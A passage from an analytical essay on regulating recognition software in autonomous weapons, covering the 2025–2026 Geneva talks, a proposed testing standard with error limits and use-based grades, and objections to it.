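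*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the expert group, characterised lethal autonomous weapons as ones that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That definition covers less of the recognition chain than the public debate might suggest. If the final text means much the same, it will not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve, however quickly that person approves them.

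The late changes came mainly from the United States and Russia. The two countries forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. The final text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

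A week later, delegates described the result very differently, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The US delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance, while the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Panamanian delegate regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice, and the Italian delegate noted that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could presumably include setting an area and a list of target types before launch, as people did for the Swedish drone.

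A mandatory review would have helped less than it might seem, because a reviewer who accepts everything without looking also satisfies the requirement. Another deletion may matter more for testing. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or the design and development of the weapons. The group's chair said that it still requires an understanding of a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had argued before the changes that such an understanding depends on predictability and reliability. An army could hardly know the effects of recognition software without measuring how often it is wrong, so the text arguably still implies testing. But a government that wants to do little testing can now point out that the text doesn't mention reliability.

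France's delegate listed several subjects that the text leaves for later, including tests and evaluations, legal reviews of modified systems, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission settings. The US delegate also named the review of modifications, which includes the question of retrained software, as unfinished work.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and can recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a UN resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the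 opponents of binding commitments. An international limit on recognition errors is therefore unlikely before 2028, and any earlier standard would have to come from individual armies or alliances.

### A candidate standard

The standard in the table combines existing rules, mine-clearance practice and the arithmetic of searching for rare targets. No army or international body has adopted it. The last column compares it with the US, British, NATO and Geneva texts.

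| Item | Candidate requirement | Cover in existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of use | State the target types, forest, season, sensor, threshold and users. Any other use needs new approval. | Partial. NATO calls for well-defined uses, and the US directive covers limits of time and area. |
| Error limits | Set separate limits for civilian vehicles, people sheltering, friendly forces, and the wounded and surrendering, as well as for misses. | None in numbers. |
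| Evidence | Show with 95% confidence that each error rate is below its limit, in every condition claimed. | Partial. The US directive requires realistic tests but no minimum amount. |
| Testers | Use testers who keep the test data secret and don't answer to the developer or the programme's manager. | Partial. The US test office is independent but has half its former staff. |
| Declining to fire | Don't attack unfamiliar objects or operate outside the tested conditions. Never loosen the threshold in flight. | Partial. The US directive requires a weapon to stop or ask in some cases. |
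| Retesting | Retest after a change in software, sensor, season or forest, or in the opponent's paint and decoys. | Good for software changes, weaker for the rest. |
| Incident reports | Record every wrong attack and near miss with the software version, and warn all users of that version. | Partial. The Geneva text deals with accountability but leaves its practical application for later. |
| Withdrawal | Suspend the software automatically after a preset number of errors. Only the independent testers can lift the suspension. | No preset number. |

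The error limits are the largest addition. They should start from the number of wrong attacks an army would accept, because an error rate that looks acceptable can still mean many wrong attacks. Suppose the army will accept one civilian vehicle wrongly marked for attack in every 100 searches of the hypothetical forest. If the forest contains 200 civilian vehicles each time, the software must classify 20,000 of them in 100 searches and may wrongly mark only one. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take a test on about 60,000 different civilian vehicles without an error. If the forest contains only two civilian vehicles, the limit is one in 200, and about 600 vehicles would be enough.

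No army is likely to test 60,000 vehicles, so in practice the standard would keep a weapon that strikes on its own out of busy forests, because nobody could show that it was safe there. A commander would also need recent evidence that a forest was quiet, because refugees could arrive within a day.

Testers could ask volunteers to act as wounded or surrendering people by lying still, waving or raising their hands under trees. These tests could expose a dangerous system, but they couldn't cover every way a frightened person might surrender. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as tanks that are military however they are used. The candidate standard adopts both limits for weapons that strike on their own. These limits would rule out attacks by such weapons on a civilian lorry that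 an army has borrowed, since its appearance doesn't show who is using it. The error limits would still be necessary because software could mistake a tractor for a tank.

The rule against loosening the threshold in flight addresses the "go for broke" plan, in which a weapon near the end of its flight attacks almost anything. A weapon that declines to attack also needs a safe way to end its flight, such as returning or landing with its warhead disarmed. If it can only crash at a random place, declining may just endanger people somewhere else.

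### Grading the standard by use

The standard could have four grades, so that a squad that wants help searching a wood doesn't have to wait for the evidence needed for an autonomous weapon.

| Use | Main error to limit | What the test must include | Response to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting a searcher | Missed targets, and false alarms that waste the searcher's time | Ordinary users on long searches | Mark the place "unidentified" |
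| Proposing targets for a person to approve | Wrong attacks approved by that person | Reviewers working at combat pace | Withhold the label and get another view |
| Following a target that a person chose | The lock moving to another object | Branches, smoke and similar vehicles nearby | Break off the attack |
| Attacking without approval | Wrong attacks on each kind of victim | Forests with no targets, civilians present, and an opposing team | Don't attack |

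The first grade could allow several false alarms for each real target if the searcher has time to check them. For the second grade, testers measure the software and the reviewer together. If a reviewer rejects 80% of wrongly marked civilian vehicles, the software can make five times as many of these errors without increasing the number of wrong attacks. That allowance applies only to reviewers who have shown they can do this with civilian vehicles seen through leaves.

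The grade should also depend on how reviewers behave in practice, since some approve targets without examining them. If records show that reviewers accept nearly every target within a few seconds, the system should have to meet the limits for attacking without approval. The US directive bases its senior review mainly on whether an operator selects the target, so a system can fall under the lighter rules even if its operator is rushed.

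The targeting doctrine's "human monitoring" belongs in the last grade too if the attack goes ahead unless the person objects in time.

### Objections

Commanders can reasonably object that they can't wait for four seasons of tests during a war. Hegseth has written this concern into policy for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his September 2026 instruction to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Under the instruction, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information, and services can't repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers should grant interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

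Much of this would fit the candidate standard. Sharing test results avoids pointless work, and a time-limited approval could cover the conditions already tested. Software that passed in bare woods in February could enter service at once, with approval that expires when the leaves come out. Ten days may be enough to read a test report, but not to collect the evidence if nobody has flown tests over a summer forest. A drone attacking a base is an easier case, since it is in the open and people may die within minutes if defenders wait.

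An army in danger of defeat might still do better to use a poorly tested weapon than none. The standard could therefore allow waivers, as the US directive does. It could require that a named person sign each waiver, that the waiver expire within weeks, and that every attack be recorded. Waivers could still become routine in a long war, and there is no good solution to that risk.

A second objection is that opponents won't comply. The deadlock in Geneva makes this a realistic fear. In the example by Kish and colleagues, capping wrong attacks lowered the chance of hitting a target by eight percentage points, a loss that an opponent without a cap would avoid. But the legal duty to protect civilians doesn't lapse when the other side breaks it. An army also benefits from most of the standard whatever its opponent does, because the same tests show how often its weapons would hit its own trucks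 or be wasted on dummies.

Published limits could help an enemy more directly. If an opponent knew that a weapon would not attack anything within 50 metres of a tractor, it could park tractors beside its tanks. The army could publish the method, the kinds of victim and the limits for each, while keeping secret the thresholds, the rules for when the weapon holds fire and the detailed results. Independent testers with security clearance would check the secret part. The public would then have to trust the testers, which is a real loss and another reason why cutting their staff matters. Some secrets wouldn't last long anyway, since an opponent can learn from watching which vehicles survive.

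The hardest objection is that people also misidentify targets. Russia's delegate in Geneva claimed that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm of war. A tired, frightened soldier may well identify targets less accurately than a good classifier. If software leads to fewer wrong attacks, requiring it to be nearly perfect could lead to more civilian deaths. The standard should therefore also test people without the software, using the same images and time limit. The published Maven figures can't serve as this baseline because they don't include false alarm rates.

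Software and soldiers with equal error rates wouldn't be equally dangerous. Different soldiers make different mistakes, while 1,000 drones with the same network may all mistake the same model of tractor for a tank. Software can also attack far more often. If it is wrong half as often as a person but makes ten times as many attacks, it makes five times as many wrong attacks. An army that relies on the comparison with people would have to show that the software does at least as well as they do for each kind of victim, and then limit the number of attacks as well as the error rate.
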